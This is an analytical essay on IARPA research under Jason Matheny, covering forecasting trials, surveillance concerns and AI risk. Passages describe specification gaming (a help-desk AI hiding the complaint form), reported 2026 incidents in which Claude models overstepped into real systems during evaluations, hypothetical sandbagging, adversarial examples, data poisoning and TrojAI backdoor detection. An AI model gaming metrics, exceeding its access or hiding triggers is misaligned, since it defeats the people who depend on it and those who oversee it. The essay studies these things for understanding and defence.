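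On the two-sided Brier scale, SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065 and the control group's best scored 0.3398. This is about 10% less error, but the machines contributed little of it directly. Benjamin and colleagues estimated how much of the gap each change would have closed:

1. Combining the control group's forecasts with SAGE's formula closed 31% of it.
2. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own paid participants brought this to 97%.
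3. Adding machine forecasts to the combination closed the last 3%.

SAGE's best method therefore used forecasts from both groups, which together had about twice as many people as the control group. Machines may also have helped indirectly, because the combined forecasts of people who saw machine forecasts had 6% less error than those of people who did not. But only the more skilled forecasters seemed to benefit, and none of the separate effects was statistically significant.

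The best machine model simply averaged two standard methods for extending a series of past figures, and it clearly beat a more complex neural network. On 153 questions with suitable data, the model did better than a plain average of human forecasts and slightly worse than the best human-only combination. People and machines tended to do badly on different questions, which is a good reason to combine their forecasts. When Benjamin and colleagues removed some of the human forecasts, adding the machine forecasts also limited the loss of accuracy. A hybrid system could therefore cover more questions with the same number of people.

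Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff who moderated the discussion at Harvard, recalled that linguists in his Army intelligence unit had once expected software to take their jobs within two years, but almost 20 years later it had not. Matheny replied that IARPA wanted to help analysts and that "we're a long way from replacing human analysts". He wanted machines to reduce an ocean of data to a "kiddie pool" that an analyst could examine. The 2019 trial supports him, at least for the machines of that time, because only about 45% of its questions came with a clear data series for a model to use.

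The trial is a poor guide to how AI forecasters compare with superforecasters in 2026, because it mostly used statistical models for its machine forecasts and paid online workers for its human ones. Language models can now read the news and estimate a probability for a question that has no data series. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a literature review, concludes that AI still does worse than people where data are sparse or the situation is uncertain, but models have improved so quickly that this may already be out of date. A fair comparison would follow IARPA's rule and have both sides answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. The rule matters even more for language models, because their training data may include the outcomes of past questions.

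### Brains, languages and photographs

IARPA's other machine-learning programs worked on problems that companies had little reason to solve or that involved too much material for analysts.

MICrONS studied how animals learn from few examples. Matheny pointed out that a toddler can recognize a chair without seeing a thousand of them, while most machine-learning systems needed thousands of examples. Researchers in the program looked for the reason in circuits that repeat across the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Matheny expected the work to take about ten years to produce useful results.

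Babel and MATERIAL dealt with speech recognition and translation. Technology companies concentrate on languages with many customers, but intelligence agencies may suddenly need any language. Matheny said the programs cut the training time for a system from 9–12 months to a week. He called this an improvement of about two orders of magnitude (100-fold), but by his own numbers it was about 40- to 50-fold. He also claimed a 100-fold improvement for some of the speech-recognition work without saying what IARPA had measured.

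Finder estimated where a photograph was taken from features such as the skyline, buildings, rocks and plants. Matheny told Harbert that the classic case was a picture of Osama bin Laden in a cave that analysts wanted to locate. He said that Finder was about a 100,000-fold improvement over comparable techniques and had led to important operational successes. The 100,000-fold figure is again Matheny's own, and it could refer to speed, the size of the area left to search or something else, so it can't be compared with the 10% gain in the forecasting competition.

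### Why give up accuracy for an explanation?

Matheny said at Harvard that IARPA had required explanations in several programs and was willing to accept lower performance, such as a 10% loss, to get them. His reason was that analysts will not use a tool they do not trust, however well it does in tests.

Mercury's analysts would not trust a warning until they could see which intercepts had led to it. Rosenbach agreed that nobody would want to tell the Secretary of Defense that a machine had detected a Russian mobilization without being able to say why. EMBERS recorded the messages and models behind each warning so that analysts could check them, and it also wrote a short summary in English. CREATE addressed the human side of the same problem. Matheny described it as applied philosophy meant to help analysts argue and reason better.

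An audience member asked about a harder case, in which a computer runs 100 trillion simulations and reports a 73% chance that China will attack within a week, but nobody can check its reasoning. Matheny replied that governments had used statistical models of military tension for decades without letting them make the decision. His reply is reassuring about who decides, but it leaves open how much weight such a forecast deserves. IARPA's tournaments suggest part of an answer, because a long record of accurate forecasts is a reason to trust a system even if nobody can check its reasoning. But wars are rare, so even a system with an excellent record on other questions could have almost no record of forecasting them.

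### Could the government use these tools on Americans?

Rosenbach's main objection was about surveillance. He argued that IARPA was building the algorithms, had the computing power and restricted only the data, so somebody "not as nice" could run the same tools on data about Americans.

Matheny said he worried about this. In one program that used social media, researchers removed all posts in English or from the United States, even though this probably made the system less accurate. Aladdin, which searched online videos for terrorist material, used only videos from overseas. IARPA also reviewed every program for its effects on privacy and civil liberties and, before funding it, asked how someone might misuse the technology.

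He also pointed to HECTOR, which worked on homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with data without decrypting it. Suppose a hospital records a 1 for each patient with flu and a 0 for everyone else, then encrypts the numbers. A computer can add them up without being able to read them. Whoever holds the key then decrypts only the total, so health officials learn how many patients have flu but not which ones.

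The filters protect Americans during the research, but they don't adequately address Rosenbach's point because a later user could remove them. HECTOR comes closer, but it helps only if data holders choose to use it and keep control of the key. Matheny also said that IARPA mostly funded open-source software because outsiders could find its flaws. Open access to the code makes the software more secure, but also easier to copy and misuse.

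Foreign governments could also misuse a protest forecaster. Muthiah and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a government might address a grievance if it learns of it early, and that better information about public opinion could help some dictatorships move peacefully to democracy. A government could just as easily use the extra week to arrest the organizers. When OSI began, ODNI promised in *IARPA Announces New Research Program* that OSI would not use information that identified or tracked individuals. Yet an EMBERS warning of a violent protest in Caracas in February 2014 listed the opposition leader Leopoldo López among the "major players". López was a public figure already in the news, but a repressive government would want such a list.

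## What did Matheny say about AI and other dangerous technologies?

Matheny's worries about misuse extended beyond surveillance. In December 2016, sixteen months into his directorship, he told Eaves that he spent the most time worrying about biology, cyber and AI. He discussed AI again at the Harvard forum, which *Cyber Security Project Launches Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Dugas, 2018) dates to February 2018. The Statecraft interview took place in 2023, five years after he left IARPA, so it is weaker evidence of what he thought and did as director.

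### Why biology, cyber and AI?

Matheny said in 2016 that all three technologies rely on widely available knowledge and equipment that have legitimate uses. They therefore have few distinctive signs. A uranium enrichment plant is large and unusual, but a laboratory that edits genomes for a weapon can look much like one that makes vaccines. The three technologies also let one person do damage that once took a state. Intelligence agencies mostly watch states, and the threat of retaliation may not deter a sociopath or the leader of an apocalyptic cult.

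Biology worried him for the extra reason that organisms copy themselves. He said that a nuclear weapon left in a room for a month is still one weapon, while a small stock of a pathogen can become a large arsenal. Techniques that had once required graduate training had reached high schools. IARPA had increased its spending on biosecurity more than on anything else over the previous year.

Matheny was more afraid of biological accidents than of terrorism or warfare, because far more people work with organisms innocently than want to do harm. A researcher might unintentionally make a microbe more virulent or resistant to vaccines, let a known pathogen escape, or alter an organism that is important to the environment. This is a good argument that accidents will be more common than attacks, but a weaker one that they will do more harm. An attacker can choose the worst pathogen and the worst place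 to release it, so rare attacks could still cause more harm than common accidents, and Matheny did not estimate the harm from either.

### What could replace treaties?

Eaves pointed out that arms control depends on treaties and on tracking goods, and asked how it could work for technologies with cheap ingredients. Matheny doubted it could. He said nobody could stop the spread of deep-learning algorithms, the methods behind most recent AI, even though someone might use them to aim commercial drones. He cited a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others that an individual might someday build a private air force from commercial technology.

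His doubts seem more justified for biology and ordinary software than for the most powerful AI systems. At Harvard in 2018, he said that recent gains in AI owed about as much to computing power as to data. Unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy, advanced chips are hard to make, and in 2023 he noted that most of their manufacture had moved to close US allies and partners. Governments may therefore be able to limit access to the computing power the strongest systems need, an option he did not discuss with Eaves.

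Instead of treaties, Matheny wanted better ways to judge the intentions of people who could misuse a technology and to prevent and detect accidents. Judging intentions is hard without watching many innocent people, which again raises Rosenbach's objection about surveillance.

IARPA tried a less intrusive approach in a study called Bystander Research in Technical Environments (BRITE). Researchers looked for ways to make scientists, particularly foreign ones, more likely to report a colleague who handled dangerous organisms carelessly. People tend to dislike informers, so the researchers wanted to make reporting a normal part of laboratory work, and they ran experiments in real laboratory conditions. The study was still under way in December 2016, and Matheny gave no results.

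### What is "digital Flubber"?

Eaves also asked about *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of very advanced AI. Matheny thought some of the concerns were legitimate but not immediate. "AI risks are more like digital Flubber than Terminator," he said. In the Disney comedy, Flubber is a rubbery goo that bounces out of its inventor's control. The harm Matheny described comes from a badly programmed system that does what people literally told it to do instead of what they meant.

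Suppose a company wants fewer computer faults, so it tells an AI system to reduce the number of complaints to its help desk. The system can fix faults, but it can also make the complaint form hard to find. If the company measures only complaints, the second method scores just as well and may be much easier. The system could choose it without malice, and a more capable system may find more shortcuts of this kind.

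Matheny used the same image at Harvard in February 2018. Rosenbach had asked him to choose between the views of Vladimir Putin, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Putin had said that the leader in AI would rule the world, Musk thought competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war, and Zuckerberg considered Musk's talk of doom irresponsible. Matheny asked for a fourth option. He worried about poorly specified systems and bad sensor data, and pointed out that trading algorithms and automated power grids had already gone out of control.

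In the 2016 interview, he endorsed research on explaining why AI systems behave as they do, testing them before release, and keeping the goals of a self-modifying system close to what its designers intended. He thought people should start now on safety measures they might need in 20 years. He praised two recent White House reports for covering these subjects sensibly. He had helped to lead one of them, though he told Eaves that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had led it. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) lists Matheny and the NSF's Lynne Parker as co-chairs of the task force that wrote it.

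The plan does give safety a prominent place, as one of seven research strategies. It names four sources of danger:

- environments too complex for anyone to test every situation;
- systems that keep learning after release and become hard to predict;
- goals that do not match what the programmer intended;
- differences in how people respond to the system.

The third describes digital Flubber in more official language. The task force also considered AI that rewrites its own software. In one short paragraph, it called for research on ways to monitor whether such a system still follows its designers' goals, confine it during evaluation, infer what its users value, and build in values that provably survive self-modification. Matheny said at Harvard that the plan was still guiding agencies' investments under the next administration, but he did not say how much of the money went to safety.

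Some of the AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 fit the Flubber image well. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations during tests, and Infosecurity Magazine reported a fourth case that September. Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They recklessly pursued their assigned task where nobody meant them to. The image describes what went wrong after that less completely, because the models had evidence that the systems were real and discounted it. It would fit even less well if a system secretly did worse than it could on some tasks, such as safety research. Such a system would not be taking its instructions too literally,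 although a badly specified training goal could still be the cause. Matheny's 20-year horizon also looks too long, since Anthropic's incidents happened within ten years.

### How can someone fool or sabotage an AI system?

People can also make AI systems fail deliberately. Matheny said at Harvard that computer science students had made a parlor trick of getting an excellent image classifier to mistake a tank for a school bus. They did it with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error.

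Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. Imagine a very simple classifier that looks at 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1:

1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. A total above zero means "tank" and a total below zero means "school bus".
2. A picture of a tank gets a total of +6.
3. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01.
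4. Each change lowers the total by only 0.001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 10. The new total is −4, so the classifier's answer is "school bus".

A person would probably notice no difference. Real classifiers are more complicated, but small changes can accumulate in them in a similar way.

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from. Matheny described hackers who release a lot of malicious software with a shared feature, so that a company's defenses learn to look for it. The hackers then send the malicious software they want to get through, without that feature.

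He was hopeful about training systems on encrypted data, which he said would protect privacy, prevent poisoning and stop people from working out the training data from the finished model. That last risk is why a classifier trained on secret data is itself secret, which limits who can use it. His claim about poisoning seems too strong, because an attacker who supplies bad examples before encryption can still corrupt the training, and encrypted examples are harder to check.

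IARPA's best-known program on such sabotage, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), began after Matheny left. Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018) reported that IARPA asked companies to comment on the proposed program in December 2018, about three months after Dixon took over. IARPA's *TrojAI* dates the proposers' day to February 26, 2019, and the program started in 2020. Matheny had said in February 2018 that IARPA was investing in protection against poisoning, so some of the groundwork may date from his time.

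A trojan is a hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a model and can set off with a chosen trigger. IARPA gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The model works normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem.

TrojAI's teams competed to detect trojans in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers, is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that sets off the hidden behavior. It was arguably the most successful method in the competition, but it required a lot of computing power.

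Neither method solved the problem. Reese and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet be certain of removing a trojan without damaging the model, and that traditional detection methods are unworkable for large language models. They also found that models develop similar weaknesses by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these too, which makes sabotage harder to distinguish from the poor specification that worried Matheny.

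### Should machines control weapons?

At Harvard, Matheny gave both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons. Supporters argue that people under stress make bad decisions about lethal force, while opponents want people to keep meaningful control. He sided with the opponents, mainly because machine learning was still easy to fool. That reason would weaken if the systems became reliable, so it supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one. Rosenbach thought the question was easy. He said that he could barely get Siri to find a hamburger restaurant, and that the Pentagon approved its most sensitive strikes only after several briefings and many hard questions.

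Matheny was most worried about nuclear weapons. He cited Perimeter, a Russian system that, as he described it, uses ground sensors to detect a nuclear attack and then retaliates automatically, even if the attack has destroyed the Kremlin. Its designers sensibly wanted to make retaliation certain so that leaders would have less reason to rush to launch on a doubtful warning. But a terrorist bomb, a faulty sensor or a computer error might set it off.

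A student asked how this differed from the existing danger, given how many false alarms there had already been. Matheny replied that every time, a person had saved the world by looking at the data and deciding it made no sense. The history supports keeping a person involved, but it can't show that people are reliable, because if a false alarm had ended in nuclear war, few people would be left to study it.

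When another audience member asked about China, Matheny said that its AI plan, with targets such as 98% accuracy in speech recognition and 95% in translation, read almost like an IARPA program. He did not want the United States to copy it. He thought America's advantage came from universities and companies that explore many ideas without central direction. This view is in some tension with his own work, since IARPA also sets numerical targets, but its program managers let the teams choose their methods.

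He acknowledged that China published more machine-learning research, but said the United States led after adjusting for quality by removing self-citations. That judgment was about research papers in early 2018 and is a poor guide to how the two countries compare now. Reese and colleagues mention R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among the major developments since TrojAI ended.

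### Would IARPA regret inventing it?

Matheny thought that research agencies should consider such dangers before they pay for a technology. At Harvard he said that IARPA asked how others could use an invention against the United States, how to prevent theft and misuse, and under what conditions its creators would regret it. He told The Cipher Brief, in an undated interview from his time at IARPA, that program managers had to consider whether they would regret an invention if it did not stay secret. These remarks confirm that some of the questions were in use while he was director. The fullest list comes from Statecraft in 2023. In substance, it runs:

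- How long would a major rival need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it? How long would a terrorist group need, with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s?
- Would the United States regret the work if somebody leaked, stole or copied it, and what advantage would remain?
- How might foreign intelligence agencies misread the program, and how could IARPA reduce that risk?
- Can defenses come before offensive uses, or at least alongside them?
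- Can the design make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
- Which exercises with a red team, a group that plays the enemy, would help to answer these questions?

The regret question depends partly on how likely theft is. In 2023, Matheny suggested assuming at least a 10% chance that somebody will steal an advanced secret technology. Suppose the technology brings a benefit B if it stays secret and does harm H if a rival steals it. With a 10% chance of theft, the project is worthwhile on average only if 0.9B exceeds 0.1H, so H must be less than nine times B. For research that IARPA publishes, the chance that a rival can copy it is close to 100%, so the research is worthwhile only if the United States is better off even when everyone has the technology.

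IARPA therefore also had to decide what to keep secret. Matheny told Eaves in 2016 that research could stay open if there was no intelligent adversary to exploit it, if it was too early for anyone to use, or if the United States depended on the technology more than others did and would gain most from making it safer. In 2023 he called this review "research technology protection" and said that some problems he had expected to keep secret turned out to gain little from secrecy, and that researchers could not have solved them without openness. He also thought officials trusted secrecy too much, because guards, gates and bans on phones are so inconvenient that they feel effective.

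Fun GCAT, the DNA-screening program that Julias managed, began under Matheny and ended years after he left. IARPA requested proposals in September 2016, and the program ran from June 2017 to September 2022. Companies that make DNA to order need to recognize dangerous requests. Existing software compared each order with a list of known sequences, which worked badly for short or heavily engineered sequences. Fun GCAT's software instead estimated which organism a sequence came from, what it did and how dangerous it was.

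IARPA's *Fun GCAT* reports that the software was 500 times more computationally efficient than the best existing methods and gave stable results on sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. These are useful gains, but the summary doesn't include how many dangerous orders the software misses or how many harmless ones it flags, which a DNA company would also want to know.

Matheny did not say how Fun GCAT fared on the added questions. The screening software seems to do well on most of them, because it is defensive and a rival who copied it would mainly gain a way to screen DNA. The main risk is that an attacker with a copy could keep changing a design until it passed. The program's laboratory work is harder to judge. Its researchers looked for genes that disrupt the immune system and found new functions for dozens of virus genes, and these findings could help someone make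 a virus more harmful as well as help to recognize a dangerous one. Because an American intelligence agency paid for the work, a foreign government might also mistake it for preparation for a biological weapon. These risks are reasons to be careful about what to publish, but not necessarily to give up the research.

Fun GCAT was also an attempt to add security to a technology after it had been developed. In 2023, Matheny said that anyone could recreate smallpox with a commercial DNA synthesizer for under $100,000, and that nobody had asked at the start whether security could be built into the machines. He wanted AI developers to avoid the same mistake, and he was encouraged that most major AI companies were sincerely trying to find out how people could misuse their products.

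He was more critical of the ARPA agencies, which usually start programs without a red team to imagine that the program has succeeded and work out how an enemy would respond. He told Statecraft that this is partly because it is awkward to attack something you are spending a lot of time and money on. Red teams also cost money, and managers tend to see them as outside a research agency's job. Matheny rejected that last reason because he doubted that any other agency was better qualified. He said the independent centers that test IARPA's programs could do the work, but agencies normally ask them only whether a technology works, not how they would defeat it or what they would do with a stolen copy.
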